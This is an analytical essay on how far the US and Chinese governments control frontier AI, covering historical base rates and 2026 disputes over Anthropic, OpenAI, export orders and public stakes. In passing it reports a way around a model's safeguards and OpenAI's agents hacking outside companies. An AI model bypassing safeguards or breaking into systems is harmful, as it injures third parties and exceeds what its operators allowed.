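The company with the best AI has no military, and a government may have no leading model of its own, so whether a lead in AI turns into power over other states depends on how far governments can work with AI companies or control them. Aschenbrenner expects the US government to be running the most important work by 2028. At the end of 2026, companies still do nearly all of it, although in June the government took a leading model off the market in a single evening.

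### Four kinds of state power

A government can pay for a technology, own it, direct the research, or decide who may use the result. It can do any one of these without the others, and people who argue about "state control" often mean different ones.

| Technology | Pays for it | Owns it | Directs the research | Decides who may use it |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Atomic bomb, 1942–45 | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes |
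| B-29 bomber | Yes | The aircraft, not the maker | Sets requirements, while Boeing designs | Yes |
| Human Genome Project | Largely | No | Yes | No, the data are public |
| Strong encryption, 1990s | Some of it | No | No | Yes, for exports |

Encryption is the closest precedent for the events of 2026. Companies and academics wrote most of the software, but the US government classed the strongest versions as munitions and required a licence to export them. It dropped most of these controls in 2000, when foreign companies were already selling equivalent products.

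### How often the US government controlled an invention

The researcher Bill Anderson-Samways compiled a list of important innovations from 1886 to 2023, including the computer and the first synthetic virus. He looked for general-purpose technologies, ambitious goals that a scientific field had openly set itself, and technologies with both civilian and military uses. A later study used his list of 27.5 cases to estimate how likely the US government is to control the first AGI.

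The study counts a project as government-controlled if the government made at least half of the important decisions, so a joint project with a company can qualify but ordinary regulation does not. When several organisations shared the work, the study credits the government with a fraction of a case.

| Group | Cases | Under US government control | Share |
|---|---|---|---|
| All innovations | 27.5 | 7.7 | 28% |
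| World wars and Cold War | 15.5 | 5.4 | 35% |
| Peacetime | 12 | 2.3 | 19% |
| Cost over $1 billion, scaled to today's economy | 8 | 3 | 38% |
| Cheaper | 19.5 | 4.7 | 24% |

Because leading AI models are so expensive, the study also gave the expensive cases triple weight, which raised the overall figure to 31 per cent. It offers these figures as rough starting points for a forecast, and their uncertainty is large. Even if every label were right and the cases were a random sample, the true rate could be anywhere from about 15 to 47 per cent because of sampling error alone. Relabelling a single expensive project could change the 38 per cent figure for such projects to 50 or 25 per cent.

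The labels are also open to dispute. The study counts the aeroplane as having no government control, but a critic pointed out that Boeing, Lockheed and Grumman were working for the government in the Second World War. The decoding of the human genome gets the same label, although the US government initiated, directed and mostly funded the Human Genome Project. The study's author replied that most of the labels came from Anderson-Samways, who credits the aeroplane to the Wright brothers, and that they should be reasonable on average. Counting both cases as fully controlled would raise the overall rate from 28 to 35 per cent.

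The critic then argued that, by the Wright brothers' rule, the question about AI is already settled, because Warren McCulloch, Walter Pitts and Frank Rosenblatt invented neural networks with hardly any government involvement. But the US Navy paid for Rosenblatt's work on the perceptron, an early neural network. Whether the government was "involved" depends on which of its powers is meant and at what date, so a single label isn't enough to describe its role.

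The study still shows that the US government has been in charge often enough that a state project would not be unusual, though in most cases it was not in charge. When it was, outside contractors completed only 22 per cent of the work. The Boeing-style contract that Aschenbrenner allows for would therefore be the rarer form of government control, but 1.7 cases out of 7.7 are too few to establish a pattern.

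### Who builds the models now

Stanford University's AI Index found that companies produced nearly 90 per cent of notable AI models in 2024, up from 60 per cent the year before. Epoch AI estimated that companies owned about 80 per cent of the computing power in a sample of the world's AI supercomputers in 2025, up from 40 per cent in 2019. Both figures are more than a year old, but nothing since suggests governments have caught up. The models that set records on Epoch AI's capabilities index in 2026 came from Google, OpenAI and Anthropic.

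The US government's best-known AI programme is the Genesis Mission. The Department of Energy is connecting the supercomputers and scientific data of its 17 national laboratories into one platform, where it plans to train models for science and run AI agents that test hypotheses. The government owns the laboratories, directs the research and decides who may use the platform. But it does not direct how OpenAI or Anthropic makes its best models, and it relies on companies to contribute part of the computing power, whereas in the Manhattan Project the government funded the companies' work.

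### The Pentagon and Anthropic

The first confrontation of 2026 began when Anthropic tried to limit how the US government could use its model Claude. The Pentagon wanted to use Claude for "all lawful purposes", according to Axios' *Judge blocks Pentagon's Anthropic blacklist* (2026). Anthropic insisted on excluding mass surveillance of Americans and fully autonomous weapons.

On 27 February Trump told every federal agency to stop using Anthropic's technology, and the defence secretary, Pete Hegseth, told the Pentagon to label the company a supply-chain risk. Both announced this on social media without citing any legal authority, as the lawyers Mortlock, Mosman and Levine (2026) noted in *Anthropic Designated a “Supply Chain Risk”*. The formal letters were dated 3 March. No American company had received this designation before, according to Mayer Brown's *Anthropic Supply Chain Risk Designation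 Takes Effect* (2026).

Anthropic (2026) explained in its brief to the appeals court that the Pentagon had invoked two laws. Two courts therefore heard the dispute, and they reached opposite results.

| Date | Court | Ruling |
|---|---|---|
| 26 March | District court, San Francisco | Suspends one designation |
| 8 April | Appeals court, Washington | Refuses to suspend the other |
| 27 August | District court, San Francisco | Strikes down the first designation as unlawful |
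| 25 September | Appeals court, Washington | Upholds the second by two votes to one |

In San Francisco, Judge Rita Lin found that the government had punished Anthropic for its views. She noted that the Pentagon had kept pursuing work with the company after calling it a danger, which is inconsistent with suspecting it of sabotage. The appeals court majority in Washington thought the Pentagon's fear was reasonable. Judge Gregory Katsas wrote that Anthropic might alter Claude to refuse military tasks, according to Associated Press' *Federal court says US government can label Anthropic a supply chain risk* (2026). Anthropic said it disagreed with the ruling and might ask the full appeals court to review it.

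The Pentagon used its power as a customer, which is fairly weak. Anthropic says the label has cost it billions of dollars in lost business, according to Military Times' *US appeals court upholds Pentagon’s blacklisting of Anthropic* (2026), but it has kept both exceptions. The Pentagon gave up Claude without getting the terms it wanted, whereas a government that owned the model would not have had to negotiate.

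The majority's reasoning could also apply well beyond this case, because any company that runs a model on its own servers can change how the model behaves, whatever its policy on weapons. If an army can't accept that risk, it needs its own copy of the weights or its own model, and the majority's reasoning becomes an argument for a state project.

### The order of 12 June

Three days after Anthropic released Claude Fable 5 to the public, the commerce secretary, Howard Lutnick, ordered the company not to give any foreign national access to Fable 5 or to Mythos 5, a less restricted version, without a licence. He threatened criminal and civil penalties but did not say why the restriction was necessary, according to Business Standard's *Howard Lutnick's letter to Anthropic warned of curbs on top AI models*.

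The order covered foreigners inside the United States, including those who worked for Anthropic. Anthropic switched both models off for everyone that evening instead of trying to sort its customers by nationality. Mondaq's *AI Company Anthropic Suspends Access To Claude Fable 5, Claude Mythos 5* (2026) calls the order the first known use of American export controls against a particular frontier model.

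Anthropic said in its *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026) that it believed officials had learned of a way around some of the model's safeguards. It considered the problem minor and warned that applying the same standard across the industry would stop nearly every new release. It still wants the government to be able to block unsafe models through a legal process that is transparent, fair and based on technical facts.

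Trump told Axios (2026) that he had come to see Anthropic as a national security threat that week, though relations had since improved. On 26 June the government let Anthropic offer Mythos 5 to some trusted American organisations, and on 30 June it lifted the controls on both models. Lutnick said his department had worked with the company to "analyze and approve" Fable 5, according to the broadcaster CNA. Anthropic had added new safeguards in the meantime.

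### GPT-5.6 and its approved customers

While Fable 5 was still offline, two White House offices asked OpenAI to hold back its next model, GPT-5.6. The government had never before asked an American company to restrict a model ahead of its launch, according to Axios' *Trump administration asks OpenAI to limit next model release* (2026). OpenAI agreed, and on 26 June it released the model only to customers whose names it had shared with the government. According to Quartz (2026), Altman told his staff that officials were approving access "customer by customer" and that the first group would number about 20.

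OpenAI described the arrangement as voluntary. No order required it, but the company had just seen a competitor lose its best product overnight. OpenAI also said it did not want such a process to become permanent. Altman did not object to thorough safety tests, but he did not like "the idea of the government picking the customers".

On 9 July OpenAI released GPT-5.6 to everyone, after what it described as a green light from the government. Altman said the company had made "many changes" during the talks but did not say what they were, according to Smillie (2026), in *Altman says OpenAI made ‘many changes’ during talks with U.S.*

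On 2 June Trump had told federal agencies to design a more orderly scheme, in which companies could volunteer to show the government new models up to 30 days before release, but it did not yet exist when either model was ready. Roytburg and Nolan (2026) report in *OpenAI agrees to stagger rollout of its most powerful model* that Dean Ball, a former adviser to the administration, called the result an "informal" licensing regime with no consistent rules. Companies had no published criteria to meet and no way to appeal.

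### The offer of a public stake

Altman suggested to Trump in early 2025 that the government could hold shares in OpenAI, according to NOTUS's *Trump’s Plan to Meet With AI Companies Was News to AI Companies*. In July 2026 the Financial Times reported a larger version of the idea, in which each leading AI company would give a 5 per cent stake to a public fund (summarised in Moon, 2026, *OpenAI reportedly wants all AI companies to give the US government*). Altman said a week later that accounts of the offer contained "a lot of inaccuracies".

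In an interview published on 1 October, Trump ruled out nationalising the AI laboratories but said he "might" take shares in them. Anthropic and the administration have both denied discussing a stake in the company (Stan, 2026, *Trump says the US might take a stake in OpenAI and Anthropic*). No deal for a stake in OpenAI or Anthropic is public.

The idea is less outlandish than it was a few years ago. The US government took 9.9 per cent of the chipmaker Intel in August 2025 and now holds stakes in 41 companies, according to CBS News' *The Trump administration owns stakes in 41 private businesses*. Congress voted on the bank rescues of 2008 but not on this programme.

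A 5 per cent stake carries too few votes to control a company, so the government's influence depends on the rights attached to its shares. In 2025 it obtained a "golden share" in U.S. Steel that lets it veto certain decisions. The government can also influence companies in which it owns no shares. In November 2026, when it had no stake in Nvidia, the company's board brought back Jensen Huang as chief executive less than two weeks after removing him, reportedly under heavy pressure from the White House (Mint, *‘Maybe I should do it’*, 2026).

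Owning a stake in an AI company might change the government's behaviour more than the company's. Axios' *Trump the dealmaker wants a slice of the AI boom* (2026) calculates that 2 per cent of a company worth $3 trillion would be worth $60 billion. The officials deciding whether to block the company's next model would then have a financial reason to help it grow.

### Stopping a model and making one

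Set against the four powers, the events of 2026 were very lopsided.

| Event | Paying | Owning | Directing research | Deciding who may use it |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Designation of Anthropic | Pentagon stops buying | No | No | Only in its own systems and contracts |
| Order of 12 June | No | No | Indirectly, through added safeguards | Yes, for 18 days |
| Limited release of GPT-5.6 | No | No | Perhaps, through the "many changes" | Yes, for 13 days |
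| Proposed 5 per cent stake | No | A small part | No | No |

The US government showed it could stop a release within hours, but companies had designed, paid for and announced the models it stopped. This fits neither of the usual accounts of how advanced AI arrives. In the sudden-breakthrough account, officials take over the work and continue it in secret. Here they took over nothing, and the company told the public the same evening. In the gradual-progress account, companies decide what to sell and governments regulate them, but regulators do not normally withdraw a product with hundreds of millions of users by sending a letter that gives no reasons.

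The interventions fall well short of the base-rate study's test, which requires the government to make half of the important decisions. The government decided only about deployment, for less than three weeks at a time. These delays were short relative to the pace of AI progress, since the highest score on Epoch AI's index has recently been rising by about 0.7 points every 18 days.

A government that controls the release of models can still gain control over research. Anthropic got its models back after adding safeguards, and OpenAI changed GPT-5.6 before it could sell the model freely. A government that can withhold permission indefinitely can ask for other things in return, such as early access, better security or a share of the computing power. Such pressure could produce the kind of merger Aschenbrenner imagines, which is only more or less voluntary.

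However, this power can't restrict open-weight models that people have already downloaded or that Chinese companies publish. It also mainly affects what companies sell. The June order barred Anthropic's foreign employees from using the models, but it did not stop American employees from using them for research. If an AI system's greatest value is in designing its successor, a ban on selling it leaves that value with the company and keeps rivals from studying or distilling the model. A government that blocked releases for safety could therefore widen the gap between the best private models and everyone else's.

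By September the administration had moved to a voluntary approach. After OpenAI's agents hacked outside companies, Trump and six technology companies signed an accord that asks each company for internal controls, an internal team to check them, an outside auditor and an independent board committee. The accord has no penalties and does not say who will choose the auditors, according to NDTV Profit's *'Robust Internal Control'* (2026). Trump called it "morally binding". This was a milder response than in June, when the government switched off a model over a disputed flaw, even though the break-ins had actually happened. Forecasts of a government takeover should allow for how much depends on a few officials and their mood.

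### Arguments over more state control

Some people who would lose their companies to a state project support the idea. In March 2026, during the Pentagon's quarrel with Anthropic, Altman said he had long thought "it might be better if building AGI were a government project", though it did not seem very likely on the current path (quoted in Futurism). This is compatible with his complaint in June, because a person can believe that a public institution should build AGI and still object to officials choosing a private company's customers.

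Adam Thierer rejects both "hard" nationalisation, in which the government owns AI companies outright, and "soft" nationalisation through shareholdings and profit-sharing. In the R Street Institute's *The United States Must Reject Government Control of Artificial Intelligence* (2026), he argues that competition is how an economy finds out which ideas work, and that once the government is a part-owner, officials have to decide which companies to support and which technical approaches to develop. To address concerns about wealth or safety, he prefers broad taxes and rules that apply to everyone. The proposals he opposes include Senator Bernie Sanders's plan for the public to own half of each large AI company.

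The events of June support Thierer's distrust of official discretion. But he treats very different things alike. A fund that holds 5 per cent of OpenAI and never votes would not choose any technical approach. He also has a weaker answer to Aschenbrenner's main argument, which is about theft and war. Competition helps companies discover better models, but it does not make them spend enough to protect those models from a foreign intelligence service.

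Kalash (2026) argues in *Is the Age of Purely Private-Sector AI Coming to an End?* that nationalisation has already begun, because it starts with shareholdings, subsidies, export controls and vetoes long before anyone seizes a company. That definition is too broad to be very useful, since by that definition the United States was nationalising encryption in the 1990s. His proposal is more careful. He would put any public stake in a separate fund, away from the ministries that regulate or buy AI, with few or no votes and no power over models' outputs. Companies would get no protection from lawsuits, competition law or bankruptcy.

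Kalash wants these barriers because a state that owns part of a company may be reluctant to investigate it. He also suspects that companies might offer shares to protect themselves politically. His scheme would separate ownership from the other three powers, while Aschenbrenner wants the government to hold all four. The passive fund would give the public a share of the profits but do nothing about stolen weights or an over-powerful chief executive, so someone who fears those dangers has no reason to accept it as a compromise.

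American control over access also gives other countries a reason to start state projects. In *The Moonshot*, Leicht (2026) points out that the June order cut off America's allies as a side effect of a domestic dispute. He argues that if frontier AI is decisive and Washington is unreliable, other democracies need their own frontier system, which governments would have to fund because private investors there could not. He suggests that the European Union, Canada and Australia might start, with Britain, Japan and South Korea perhaps joining later. Leicht says readers can take this as a plan or as proof that it would never work. The second reading looks stronger for now, because the members would have to match the leading companies while Washington offered each of them a better deal for leaving.

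### Companies and the state in China

China's leading AI developers are companies too, although forecasters who expect a state project often assume that China would have one. Liang Wenfeng funded DeepSeek with profits from his hedge fund, Moonshot is a start-up, and Alibaba is publicly traded. All three have published the weights of strong models. A government running a secret race would be unlikely to allow this if those models were the best it had.

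The Chinese state has some of each of the four powers. It subsidises chips and data centres, and several city governments have invested in Z.ai. State bodies hold 1 per cent of subsidiaries of Alibaba and ByteDance, and the ByteDance stake came with a seat on the subsidiary's board. Officials set national goals for AI and press companies to use Chinese chips. The state's clearest power is over use. Since August 2023, chatbots and similar services have had to be registered and pass a security assessment before companies can offer them to the Chinese public.

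In both countries, then, companies do the research and the state can block users' access to a model. The Chinese government could probably add the other powers faster, because China has no equivalent of Judge Lin and a company there could hardly spend seven months fighting the defence ministry in court. But publishing a model's weights permanently gives up control over how it is used. The Commerce Department could switch off Fable 5 because the model ran on servers that Anthropic controlled, but Beijing cannot switch off a copy of DeepSeek's R1 on a computer in Brazil. If the Chinese state began to treat frontier models as weapons, one of the first public signs would probably be that Chinese companies stopped publishing the weights, though they might also stop for commercial reasons.

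### What a secret programme could hide

Outsiders can judge only the programmes they know about. The larger the programme they might be missing, the more this gap in their knowledge matters.

A government training a frontier model from scratch in secret would struggle to hide the chips, electricity, researchers and money it needed. The $100 billion cluster Aschenbrenner expects would cost nearly as much as all US intelligence agencies spent in 2024, about $106 billion. Satellites can photograph the buildings and power lines, and only a few companies make the chips. Well-known researchers would also drop out of sight, much as Flyorov noticed in 1942 that American physicists had stopped publishing. These signs would not reveal the purpose of the work, though. If a government rented part of an ordinary company's data centre, nobody outside could tell what was running there.

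Smaller efforts could stay hidden far more easily. An intelligence agency might adapt a company's model to classified data, or discover a better training method and keep it secret, as GCHQ did with its encryption methods for more than two decades. If Byrnes is right that one graphics card could eventually train a human-level system, satellites could not detect the training.

A year with no sign of a programme is stronger evidence against a full-scale one than against a small one. To use invented numbers, if a full-scale programme had an 80 per cent chance of coming to light within a year, a year without any sign of one should cut the odds that it exists to a fifth of what they were. If a small programme had a 10 per cent chance, the same year would lower its odds by only a tenth.

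The Pentagon fought for months over the terms on which it could use Claude, and kept seeking Anthropic's help after declaring the company a risk. It would have had less reason to do either if it had a better model of its own. This is decent evidence that the Pentagon's leaders knew of no such model in early 2026. It is weaker evidence about the rest of the government, where officials can keep a secret even from the vice-president, as they did with the atomic bomb.
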